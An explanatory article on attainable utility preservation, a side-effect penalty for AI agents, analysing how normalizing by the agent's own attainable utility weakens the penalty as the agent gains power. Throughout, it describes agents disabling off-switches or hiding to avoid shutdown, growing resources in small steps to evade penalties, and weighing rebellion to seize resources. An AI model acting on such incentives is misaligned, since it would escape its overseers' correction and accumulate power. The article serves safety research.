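# Normalizing attainable utility penalties by the agent's own power

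## How the attainable utility penalty works and why it needs a scale

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial agent. The agent earns reward for the task its designers set, and loses some of that reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue other goals. Alexander Turner began developing the method in 2018, as a graduate student at Oregon State University. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli gave it a compact mathematical form and tested it in small simulated worlds.

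AUP addresses the problem that designers leave things out of reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behaviour. A factory robot rewarded only for reaching a workstation may break expensive equipment on the way, and correcting its reward function afterwards does not repair the equipment. Turner and colleagues therefore treat design as a game of many rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers notice what went wrong and supply a better one. The aim over the whole game is for the agent to still be able to do the right thing when somebody works out what that is. Since nobody can specify the right thing in advance, AUP uses a proxy and preserves the agent's ability to pursue an assortment of other goals. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct one.

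Abilities have no natural unit, so a penalty on changes in ability has none either. Designers usually set its scale by dividing it by another number, and the numbers they commonly choose depend on how powerful the agent already is.

### States, rewards and attainable utility

The agent acts in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step it is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *k*. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

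A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected discounted reward. The optimal value of a state, V(s), is the total that such a policy expects to collect from there. The Q-function gives the same kind of total for a particular first move. Q(s, a) is what the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected optimal value of the next state)

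These quantities are also called attainable utilities. Each is the expected discounted reward an agent would get for a given goal if it pursued that goal optimally from then on. The agent doesn't have to pursue the goal, so it can have a high attainable utility for stacking pallets without ever touching one.

AUP uses two kinds of reward function. The primary one rewards the agent for its assigned task. The designer also supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions used only to measure impact. This set need not include the correct reward function. In their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random.

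### The raw penalty

The last ingredient is the no-op, the action of doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal, the agent compares its attainable utility after the action it is considering with its attainable utility after a no-op. The raw penalty adds up the sizes of the differences:

raw penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where Qᵢ is the Q-function of auxiliary goal *i*. Doing nothing always has a raw penalty of zero.

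Turner and colleagues considered measuring change from other baselines. Using the agent's starting state penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Using the world as it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this problem, but can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that leads to the rubbish. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so every moment the vase stays intact counts as a deviation. The robot does best by collecting its reward and then throwing the vase away. If it instead compares acting with not acting at each step, from its current situation, it receives one penalty for the rescue and has no reason to undo it.

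But comparing an action with only one step of inaction can miss effects that take longer to appear. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch immediately changes little compared with waiting one step, because the agent could still disable it on the next. They calculate a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ). One remedy is to extend both branches, comparing "act, then do nothing for a while" with "do nothing for a while".

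Longer branches do not solve every problem. When Daniel Filan interviewed Turner for the podcast AXRP in 2021, he raised an example from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door to leave the house, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Under the no-op the vase will break, so saving it counts as a change and draws a penalty. Turner replied that following the branches further would penalize the agent for a breakage it had always planned to prevent, and he had no clean solution.

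The absolute value in the formula means that AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as much as losses. An earlier method, relative reachability, penalizes only losses. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. Once off, it can attain nothing for any goal, so hiding somewhere in the factory raises its attainable utilities compared with the no-op. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Penalizing gains also discourages the agent from accumulating money, computing power or anything else that helps with many goals at once, but a badly chosen scale can weaken this penalty without anyone noticing.

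### Why the penalty needs a scale

Multiplying an auxiliary reward function by ten leaves its optimal policies unchanged, because every policy's expected total grows tenfold, but it also multiplies the raw penalty by ten. For example, if an auxiliary goal pays 1 point per widget and an action lowers the attainable total from 50 points to 47, the raw penalty is 3. At 10 points per widget, the totals would be 500 and 470, and the raw penalty would be 30. If the designer subtracts the raw penalty directly from the primary reward, and the action earns 5 points of primary reward, it is worth taking in the first case but not in the second, even though its effect on the factory and the widgets is the same.

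Turner and colleagues prove the general version. Replace every auxiliary reward R by cR + b, with *c* positive. Each Q-value becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ). The constant drops out when the agent takes the difference, and the raw penalty comes out *c* times as large. Their remedy is to divide by a positive number in the same units, the scale:

penalized reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × raw penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

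The fraction is the scaled penalty. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts against the primary reward, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's suspicion that the primary reward is wrong. λ also depends on the units of the primary reward, so a designer who multiplies that reward by ten must also multiply λ by ten to keep the same optimal policy.

The designer can divide the penalty by either the agent's total attainable utility after a no-op or the raw penalty of some mild reference action. Both scales cancel a factor shared by all the auxiliary goals, but not one that applies to a single goal. If the designer multiplies one auxiliary reward by ten and leaves the rest unchanged, that goal dominates both the numerator and the denominator. The added constant *b* cancels out of a scale that is a difference between Q-values, but remains in a scale that is a total.

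In the notation, the scale is a function of the state. A single fixed number would be enough to remove the arbitrary unit, provided the designer converted it along with the rewards. Turner and colleagues instead chose to normalize "with respect to the agent's situation", so the same raw penalty can count for more in one state than in another. If the scale rises with the agent's power, the same raw penalty becomes a smaller scaled penalty for a powerful agent.

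This analysis concerns optimal policies, meaning those that maximize the penalized reward. Turner later warned against reading more into it, arguing that reward in training reinforces whatever computations led to it and does not simply specify the goal that the trained system ends up with. With a well-chosen scale, the penalized reward can favour cautious behaviour, but training on it may not produce a cautious system.

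### How measured power can grow

In this literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its formal measure on an agent's average optimal value across many reward functions. Money increases power because it helps with most goals, while physical restraint reduces it. The total attainable utility of a set of auxiliary goals is a rough estimate of power based on a sample of goals. This total can rise for several reasons, which are easy to confuse.

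In the simplest case, the agent gains resources, which puts it in a different state from which it can obtain more reward.

Exact Q-values already assume optimal action, so they don't change when an agent gets better at finding good plans. In a short talk published on the forum LessWrong under the pen name TurnTrout, Turner gave a counterintuitive example of a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Measured by optimal value, the person probably still has a lot of power, because some weird series of twitches might incapacitate everyone watching, even though no human would find it. Turner prefers to measure how well a particular learning algorithm, say one of roughly human ability, could achieve various goals from that position. By that measure the person has very little power, and a better algorithm would have more.

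Real agents do not have exact Q-values. The agents in *Conservative Agency* learn estimates by trial and error, moving each one slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Under standard conditions the estimates converge on the exact values. Until then, an estimate can rise just because the agent has discovered a better way to reach some goal. The raw penalty and the scale then both change, not necessarily in proportion, even though the environment has stayed the same.

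Attainable utility also rises with the horizon. A reward of 1 per step is worth 10 in total at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. (For this reason, the formal measure of power subtracts the reward of the current state, which the agent cannot control, and multiplies the rest by (1 − γ)/γ.) Not all penalties grow at the same rate as this total. An action that permanently reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 per step has a raw penalty of 2 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.99. An action that reduces it by 1 immediately, and only once, has a raw penalty of 1 at either setting. Dividing by the total therefore gives the permanent loss a penalty of 0.2 at both settings, while the penalty for the one-off loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

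So exact attainable utilities depend on resources and the horizon, but not on the agent's skill. Keeping γ fixed and using exact values helps isolate the effect of resources.

### A running example

In this example with invented numbers, an agent holds *r* units of a general-purpose resource, such as money, where *r* is 100, 900 or 9,900. The test action acquires 100 more units. It is available for only one step, so an agent that does nothing stays at *r*.

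That last condition is needed because optimal value includes whatever the agent could later acquire. After the talk, Rob Miles asked Turner whether an agent in a box that already has a good plan for getting out also already has the power that lies outside. Turner called this "the big issue" with thinking about power as optimal value. If the agent could still take the 100 units at the next step, the raw penalty for taking them now would shrink to the value lost by waiting one step.

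Two auxiliary goals respond differently to the resource *r*. For the first, attainable utility is just *r*, so each unit adds as much as the last. For the second, it is r/(r + 100), which approaches a ceiling of 1 but never reaches it, so more power adds little near the ceiling. A goal such as keeping one room clean might behave like this, since past a certain point extra money does very little for the room.

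| Units held before the action | Goal without a ceiling: after no-op → after acquiring | Raw penalty | Goal with a ceiling: after no-op → after acquiring | Raw penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 → 200 | 100 | 0.5 → 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 900 | 900 → 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 → 0.909 | 0.0091 |
| 9,900 | 9,900 → 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 → 0.9901 | 0.000099 |

Each pair of columns treats its goal as the only auxiliary goal. Adding the two penalties would be pointless at these magnitudes, because the goal with a ceiling would contribute only 0.167 to a sum of about 100.

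The action is the same in every row, and its raw penalty is 100 for every agent when there is no ceiling. Adding a ceiling makes the raw penalty fall by a factor of about 1,700 from the poorest agent to the richest, even before any normalization.

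## Dividing by what the agent could attain after doing nothing

In the version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested, the scale is the total attainable utility of the auxiliary goals after the agent does nothing for one step:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

With this no-op scale, the full formula becomes:

penalized reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

They wanted the penalty to be "roughly invariant" to the arbitrary size of the auxiliary Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which builds on AUP, calls this scale "one natural choice". It also takes little extra computation, since the agent already needs the same Q-values for the raw penalty.

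The formula requires every auxiliary reward to be positive. Suppose one auxiliary goal is worth 50 after a no-op and a second is worth −49. The scale is then 1, and an action that shifts each value by one point has a scaled penalty of 2. If the second goal is worth −51 instead, the scale is −1, the scaled penalty is −2, and the agent earns a bonus for its side effects.

During learning, dividing by a scale close to zero also magnifies any error in the estimated Q-values. Turner and colleagues prove that the penalized reward converges under the usual conditions for Q-learning, provided the scale converges to a positive number. The error bound in their proof gets worse as the smallest value of the scale shrinks.

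### The penalty as a percentage

With a single auxiliary goal, the scaled penalty is the percentage change in attainable utility. A fall from 100 to 90 gives 0.1, and so does a fall from 5,000 to 4,500. In the running example, the agent has 100 units and acquires 100 more. This doubles its attainable utility for the goal without a ceiling, so the scaled penalty is 1. For the goal with a ceiling, attainable utility rises from 0.5 to 0.667, so the scaled penalty is 0.33. A richer agent would receive a smaller penalty for acquiring the same 100 units, since they are a smaller share of what it has.

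With several goals, the formula divides the sum of the changes by the sum of the no-op values, so goals with large values count most. Suppose an action lowers one attainable utility from 100 to 90 and another from 10 to 5. The scaled penalty is 15/110, or about 0.14. If the designer multiplies only the smaller goal's reward by ten, the scaled penalty becomes 60/200, or 0.3, although the action has the same effects. A designer can avoid this by dividing each goal's change by that goal's own no-op value and then averaging, which gives 0.3 in both cases.

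The division also cancels the effect of the number of auxiliary goals on the penalty. Thirty goals produce about six times the raw penalty of five similar ones, but the scale it is divided by is also about six times as large. The designer can therefore change the size of the auxiliary set without retuning λ.

### What it costs to lose everything

If an action leaves the agent unable to attain anything for any auxiliary goal, every Qᵢ(s, a) is zero. The raw penalty is then the sum of the no-op values, which is also the scale. The scaled penalty is therefore 1, and the action reduces the agent's reward by λ, whether the no-op values sum to 3 or 3,000.

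In most of Turner and colleagues' environments, finishing the task is such an action. When the agent reaches the goal square, it receives a primary reward of 1 and the episode ends, so it can attain nothing more for any auxiliary goal. It nets 1 − λ for that step. Doing nothing forever would net 0, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. This happened in their experiments even though the environments differed and the auxiliary rewards were random.

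Without the scale, the threshold would differ from one environment to the next. If the auxiliary goals were worth 3,000 points in total, λ would have to be below 1/3,000 for the agent to finish, whereas if they were worth 3 points, a λ below 1/3 might be enough. Even with the scale, a λ below 1 does not guarantee that the agent finishes, because the penalty also covers changes the agent makes on the way to the goal.

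The fixed threshold gives the designer a starting value for λ, such as 1 for a task that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious enough. The designer still has to choose λ by trial and error, and Overman and Bayati criticize the original method for offering no principled way to find a λ that meets a given safety target.

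The penalty for losses is at most λ, because attainable utility cannot fall below zero when all the rewards are positive, but the penalty for gains has no upper limit. An action that triples every attainable utility has a scaled penalty of 2, so by this measure it has twice the impact of losing all attainable utility.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts the AUP penalty to agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world. Its auxiliary utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty is their average change, without dividing by a no-op value. The penalty cannot exceed 1 for gains or losses, but the penalty for losing everything depends on how high the utilities were beforehand. If they averaged 0.2, wiping them all out gives a penalty of 0.2.

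With the no-op scale, a scaled penalty of exactly λ also requires that the last action earn nothing for the auxiliary goals. If it earns one final step of reward, with an auxiliary reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.996, the raw penalty is 249 and the scale is 250, so the threshold moves from 1 to about 1.004. This difference hardly matters in practice, but the agent's reward at the end of an episode matters much more once the designer adds a constant to the rewards.

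### Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards

Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the scaled penalty, but adding a constant *b* does, because the extra b/(1 − γ) in each Q-value stays in the no-op scale.

At γ = 0.996, the setting in the experiments, 1/(1 − γ) is 250, so adding 1 to an auxiliary reward raises a Q-value of 100 to 350. An action that used to lower attainable utility from 100 to 90 now lowers it from 350 to 340. Its scaled penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.029, even though the best way to pursue the auxiliary goal hasn't changed.

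A designer may well have to add a constant, because the formula requires positive rewards. If an auxiliary reward ranges from −1 to 1, adding either 1.1 or 2.1 makes it positive. But adding 2.1 makes the scale 250 points larger per goal than adding 1.1 does, even though the task and its side effects are the same.

Raising λ by a factor of 3.5 would not fully compensate, because λ also sets the penalty for ending the episode, and the constant affects that penalty differently. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the standard results on harmless changes to a reward need an extra condition when episodes can end. Here, the outcome depends on whether the agent keeps receiving the constant after the episode ends. The table uses the same invented numbers and ignores the reward for the final step.

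| Auxiliary reward | Value after no-op | Value after a mild action | Scaled penalty of the mild action | Scaled penalty of ending the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Plus 1 per step until the episode ends | 350 | 340 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Plus 1 per step forever, even after the end | 350 | 340 | 0.029 | 0.286 |

If the constant stops when the episode ends, ending the episode still incurs a penalty of λ, but the penalty on the mild action is 3.5 times smaller. Raising λ from 0.67 to about 2.3 would restore the penalty on the mild action, but the agent would never finish a task with a reward of 1. If the constant continues forever, raising λ restores both penalties, but the λ threshold for finishing the task is now 3.5 instead of 1.

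In Proposition 1, titled "Invariance properties", *Conservative Agency* claims full invariance for the penalized reward when the scale is itself a penalty calculation, meaning a sum of differences between Q-values. The no-op scale is a sum of the Q-values themselves, so the claim does not establish that this scale is invariant to such changes.

Adding a constant is the simplest change that causes this problem, but potential shaping, a standard way to speed up learning, causes it too. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Bahrpeyma explains that in a continuing task this lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the optimal policy stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats adding a constant as a special case of potential shaping.

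A designer can therefore vary how strict AUP's penalty is from place to place without changing any auxiliary goal's optimal policy. Say an auxiliary goal is worth 100 after a no-op in each of two distant rooms, and shaping gives the first room a potential of 20 and the second −20. The scales become 80 and 120, so a raw penalty of 10 becomes 0.125 in the first room and 0.083 in the second. Rewards must be positive, which limits how sharply the potential can change between neighbouring states but allows gradual changes like this one.

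None of this affected the published experiments, because every auxiliary reward in them came from the same range, 0 to 1.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small grids in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each one offers a primary reward of 1 and has a possible side effect that this reward ignores:

- **Options:** on the way to the goal, the agent can push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out again.
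- **Damage:** the agent can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The best outcome is to leave the switch alone and never reach the goal.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back.
- **Interference:** the agent can block a pallet that is moving towards a person.

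Episodes last at most 20 steps. An agent that causes the side effect loses 2 points from its performance score, which it never observes.

In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. They set λ to 0.67 and γ to 0.996. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes. It moved at random for the first 4,000, then mostly followed its current best policy while exploring a little. The learning curves average 50 trials.

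This agent is "model-free", meaning it learns from experience without a model of how the world works. It compares each action with a single step of inaction. The researchers also built agents that had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead. These agents compared doing nothing throughout with acting once and then doing nothing. In an ablation study, which changes one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes, the researchers varied the baseline and tried penalizing only decreases. "Yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best outcome.

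| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary Q-learning, no penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-free AUP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
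| AUP penalizing decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Model-free AUP failed Correction because its one-step comparison misses the delayed effect of disabling the switch. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it no longer gained anything by reaching the goal.

The table shows how the choice of baseline and penalizing gains affect the results, but not how the scale does, because none of the AUP variants replaced the no-op scale with another. The comparison with relative reachability, the rival method from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), does not isolate the scale either. Relative reachability failed Correction and Offset. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, Turner argues that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's step-by-step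 baseline and penalized gains as well as losses.

The researchers also varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary goals. In Options, side effects began to appear when λ was small, which a rough calculation can explain. At λ = 0.67 the agent nets 0.33 for finishing, and if going around the crate takes two extra steps, discounting reduces that by about 0.0026. Ignoring the small penalties for the extra moves, a scaled penalty of 0.004 for wedging the crate is enough to make the detour worthwhile. At λ = 0.05 the agent nets 0.95 for finishing, and the scaled penalty would have to be about 0.15. So at the default setting, the agent might still pass even if the scale were several times too large.

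At low values of γ, the agent incurred large penalties just for moving around, because its auxiliary Q-values depended mostly on nearby squares. In a task that never ends, with a maximum reward of 1 per step, a single step's reward of 1 is half of the most an agent can attain at γ = 0.5, but only 0.4% at γ = 0.996. Performance in Options peaked at about γ = 0.996 and fell as γ came closer to 1, since the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary Q-values.

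The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary goals were enough. Random reward functions contain no information about crates or people, so it might seem that a huge number would be needed before one resembled the goal the designers had in mind. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. In a follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), AUP avoided many side effects in larger simulated worlds with just one random auxiliary goal.

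But the gridworlds are a poor test of what happens to the no-op scale as an agent becomes more powerful. The agent has no money, equipment or computing power to collect, and it can walk to most squares within a few steps, so its total attainable utility is similar almost everywhere until the episode ends. Dividing by a fixed number for each environment, with λ adjusted to match, might well have produced the same table. The closest the agent comes to gaining power is disabling the off-switch in Correction, which only lets it keep the abilities it already had.

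## When the agent's resources grow: why the same change costs less

In the running example, an agent that holds *r* units acquires 100 more. This raises its attainable utility for the goal without a ceiling by 100, whatever *r* is, so any difference in the scaled penalty must come from the denominator. Under the no-op scale, the denominator is *r*.

| Units held | Raw penalty | No-op scale | Scaled penalty | Cost in reward at λ = 0.67 |
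|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 900 | 100 | 900 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 0.0101 | 0.0068 |

The richest agent has 99 times the resources of the poorest and receives 1/99 of the penalty for the same acquisition. The penalty for losses shrinks in the same proportion, so wrecking equipment that contributes 50 points of attainable utility incurs a penalty of 0.5λ at r = 100 and about 0.005λ at r = 9,900.

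Whether the agent goes ahead depends on what it gains. If an action is worth *g* in primary reward, the agent comes out ahead when *g* exceeds λ × change / scale, or equivalently when

scale > λ × change / g

With λ = 0.67 and g = 0.05, the threshold for acquiring 100 units is 1,340. The agents with 100 and 900 units leave the extra units alone, and the agent with 9,900 takes them. (This counts only the immediate reward and penalty. Later effects make matters worse, as shown below.)

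By the same inequality, a reward of 0.05 can justify a change of at most about 7.5% of what the agent holds, which is 7.5 units at r = 100 and 739 units at r = 9,900. The no-op scale therefore limits the agent's rate of growth, and this growth compounds if an opportunity worth 0.05 comes up at every step. An agent that starts with 100 units can then grow by almost 7.5% each time and reach 9,900 in 64 steps. If the scale stayed fixed at 100, the agent could add only about 7.5 units each time and would need more than 1,300 steps.

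### Growth in small steps

Suppose the agent can go from 100 to 900 units in one large deal or in eight deals of 100 units each. The large deal has a scaled penalty of 800/100, so it costs 8λ. In the series of smaller deals, the scale rises after each one, and the total is

λ × (100/100 + 100/200 + … + 100/800) = 2.72λ

Smaller steps reduce the total penalty further. As the step size approaches zero, the sum approaches the integral of 1/r from 100 to 900, which is ln 9, so the total penalty for the same growth approaches about 2.2λ. These figures assume that each deal is available for only one step. They also ignore discounting, which would give the later penalties even less weight.

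If the denominator stayed fixed, the number of deals wouldn't matter, since eight raw penalties of 100 add up to 800, the same as the penalty for one large deal. Turner relied on a general version of this in 2018, when he considered whether splitting an agent's behaviour into finer actions could make the penalty too lenient. By the triangle inequality, the sizes of the changes along a path add up to at least the size of the overall change, so splitting an action cannot lower the total raw penalty. But that reasoning applies to the scaled penalty only if the denominator doesn't grow along the way.

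The effect is reversed for losses. Falling from 900 units to 100 in one step incurs a penalty of (800/900)λ, or 0.89λ, while losing the same amount in eight equal steps incurs 1.83λ, because the scale shrinks as the agent loses resources. An agent that minimizes this penalty would therefore build up its resources gradually and give them up all at once. A cautious designer would want roughly the reverse, since gradual losses at least give people time to object.

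A designer could remove the dependence on step size by penalizing the logarithm of the ratio between the two attainable utilities. The total penalty for growing from 100 to 900 would then be λ ln 9 regardless of how many steps the agent took, and the penalty for small changes would stay about the same as it is now. But losing everything would carry an infinite penalty, so the agent could never finish a task that ends the episode.

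*All's Well That Ends Well* proposes a different penalty, based on a measure of distance between states, and proves that its size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. The agent therefore can't reduce this penalty by splitting up a plan. But an agent that acquired 800 units, used them and gave them all back would presumably receive no penalty for the acquisition, whereas the raw AUP penalty would be 1,600.

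### Raising the scale as an investment

Turner and colleagues treat the penalized reward as the reward function of a new decision process, in which the agent maximizes its total reward over time. An agent that does this well will account for how its present actions change the scale used to penalize its later ones.

Suppose the agent has 100 units and its task requires many changes of 10, alternately spending and earning, so that *r* stays near 100. Each change incurs a penalty of 0.1λ. If the agent first doubles its holdings to 200, it incurs a single penalty of λ, and the penalty for each later change falls to 0.05λ. These reductions offset the penalty for doubling after 20 changes. If the agent can double in ten steps of 10, the total penalty for doubling is only 0.72λ, which is offset after 15 changes.

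The extra 100 units don't have to help with the task. The agent acquires them only because they reduce the penalties for its other side effects, so a penalty that should discourage accumulation encourages it. Raising λ doesn't change the break-even point, because λ multiplies the penalty for doubling its resources and the later reductions in penalty equally. A high enough λ would stop the agent from acquiring the units, but only by making the whole task not worth doing.

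Longer tasks justify larger investments. If the agent can grow in very small steps and expects to make *n* changes of 10, the total penalty for growing to *r* units and then doing the task is

λ × (ln(r/100) + 10n/r)

The total penalty is lowest when the agent grows to *r* = 10n units before making n changes, provided that is more than it already has. An agent that expects to make 990 changes would therefore first grow to 9,900 units. Its total penalty would be about 5.6λ, compared with 99λ if it made the same changes while staying at 100 units.

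Discounting weakens the incentive to grow, since the agent is penalized for the growth now and its penalties shrink only later. With one change of 10 per step and γ = 0.996, the value in the gridworld experiments, it takes 21 changes for the reductions to offset the penalty for doubling in a single step. At γ = 0.9 they never do, because even an endless series of reductions totals only 0.45λ after discounting. The break-even value of γ is about 0.95, so the problem mainly affects agents that plan far ahead, whose side effects designers have most reason to worry about.

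### Power that comes from outside

An agent can also become more powerful without doing anything, for example if its designers give it a larger budget or connect it to more machines. These resources arrive whether or not the agent acts, so the raw penalty for receiving them is zero. From the next step onwards, the no-op scale includes them.

When *r* is 100, taking 10 units incurs a penalty of 0.1λ. If the budget raises *r* to 9,900, taking another 1,000 units incurs a penalty of 0.101λ. The agent can now acquire 100 times as much for about the same penalty, even though its reward function and λ are unchanged and it did nothing to cause the increase.

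Suppose designers test an agent in a sandbox with 100 units, lower λ until it behaves usefully, and learn which side effects it will avoid at that scale. If they then deploy it with 9,900 units, it will accept side effects 99 times as large for the same reward. They could multiply λ by 99 to restore the old penalty for a fixed change. But the penalty for losing all attainable utility is λ however many units the agent has, so the agent would then refuse to finish a task that ends the episode unless the reward for finishing exceeded 99 times the old λ.

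### The buffer between reasonable and catastrophic plans

A penalty that varies with the agent's power might still be safe if catastrophic plans always receive a much larger penalty than useful ones. Turner worked out how much larger it needs to be.

Turner considers an agent that chooses among whole plans. Each plan has a utility between 0 and 1 and an impact, which for AUP is the total scaled penalty over the plan. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility − λ × impact. The designers start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it slowly until the agent does something useful. They want this to happen well before λ is low enough that the agent would choose a catastrophic plan, and he calls the gap between these two values of λ a buffer.

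In his example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3. If the most impactful reasonable plan has an impact of 1, then whenever λ is above 0.1, the penalty for a catastrophe exceeds 1, the most utility any plan can have, so doing nothing is better. At λ = 0.3, the penalty on the best reasonable plan is at most 0.3, so it still scores at least as much as the worst reasonable plan would with no penalty, and no plan below the reasonable range can beat it. As λ is lowered, the agent is therefore useful by the time λ reaches 0.3, and no catastrophe can become optimal until λ falls to 0.1.

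The buffer is a factor of 3, the ratio of impacts multiplied by the difference in utility (10 × 0.3). Turner also gives a tighter bound, which compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead of with doing nothing. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, no catastrophic plan can score highest until λ falls below about 0.067, and the buffer grows to a factor of 4.5.

This criterion is attractive because the designers don't have to list every plan the agent might consider. They need a lower bound on the ratio between the impacts of catastrophic and reasonable plans, and a rough idea of how much utility the reasonable plans offer. With the no-op scale, however, that ratio depends on how the agent carries out the catastrophe.

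In this example, the catastrophe is growth from 100 units to 9,900. The reasonable plan is a single change of 10 at r = 100, which has a raw penalty of 10 and a scaled penalty of 0.1.

| How the agent grows from 100 to 9,900 units | Total scaled penalty | Ratio to the reasonable plan, raw penalties | Ratio to the reasonable plan, scaled penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one step | 98 | 980 | 980 |
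| In 98 steps of 100 units | 5.17 | 980 | 52 |
| In very small steps | 4.60 | 980 | 46 |

Most of the buffer disappears when the agent grows gradually. A ratio of 46 still easily passes Turner's test, but few useful tasks consist of a single change. If the reasonable plan requires 20 changes of 10, its raw penalties add up to 200 and its scaled penalties to about 2. Growing to 9,900 units then has 49 times the raw impact but only about 2.3 times the scaled impact. Multiplying 2.3 by a utility difference of 0.3 gives about 0.7, so Turner's simple criterion no longer guarantees that the reasonable plan appears before the catastrophic one. The catastrophic plan may still not come first, because the criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

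A bigger catastrophe raises the total scaled penalty only slightly, since each further tenfold increase in resources adds about 2.3. An agent that grew from 100 units to 100 million in very small steps would have a total penalty of 13.8. That is 138 times the penalty for a single change of 10, although the raw change is almost 10 million times as large. Harm that the agent does after it has grown also adds little. At r = 9,900, destroying 1,000 points of attainable utility adds about 0.1 to the total, about as much as the first purchase of 10 units did.

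Turner noticed that the denominator shrinks the penalty as the agent gains power, and he later proposed dividing by the cost of inaction instead.

### When proportional change is the right measure

Measuring change in proportion to what the agent has is reasonable in some settings. For example, the totals of randomly generated auxiliary goals don't correspond to anything people care about, but percentages can at least be compared across environments.

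A fixed scale would also cancel the arbitrary units, so the reason to let the scale follow the agent's situation is practical. Larger undertakings involve larger changes. A purchasing agent with a budget of 9,900 might routinely adjust its stock by 1%, or 99 units. With the scale fixed at 100, each adjustment would incur a penalty of 0.99λ, nearly the same as the penalty for a poor agent doubling its holdings. A λ that sensibly restrained the small operation would paralyse the large one. Errors in learned values may cause a similar problem. A 1% error in an attainable utility of 9,900 is 99 points, which a fixed scale could turn into a large penalty even when nothing had actually changed.

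Whether a proportional measure is the right measure of harm depends on what the lost resources would have been worth. Suppose the designers may later want to use the agent's resources for something else. If every doubling of the stock is worth the same to them, losing 1% is equally bad at any level, and the no-op scale tracks their loss well for small changes. If every unit is worth the same, perhaps because each one pays for one person's medical treatment, losing 100 units is equally bad whether the agent started with 900 or 9,900. The no-op scale then increasingly understates the loss as the stock grows.

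Economists draw a similar distinction between two attitudes to risk. An agent with constant relative risk aversion judges a bet by the share of its wealth at stake, so it accepts larger bets as it gets richer. Under constant absolute risk aversion, it accepts the same bets at any level of wealth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends aiming for the absolute kind when training AI systems. Its main example is an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing almost unlimited resources by rebelling. With the right degree of risk aversion, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of being paid about $394, however rich it became. Forethought concedes that constant absolute risk aversion is "a bad model of human preferences" but considers it a good target for AI, because such a system does not take bigger risks as it accumulates wealth.

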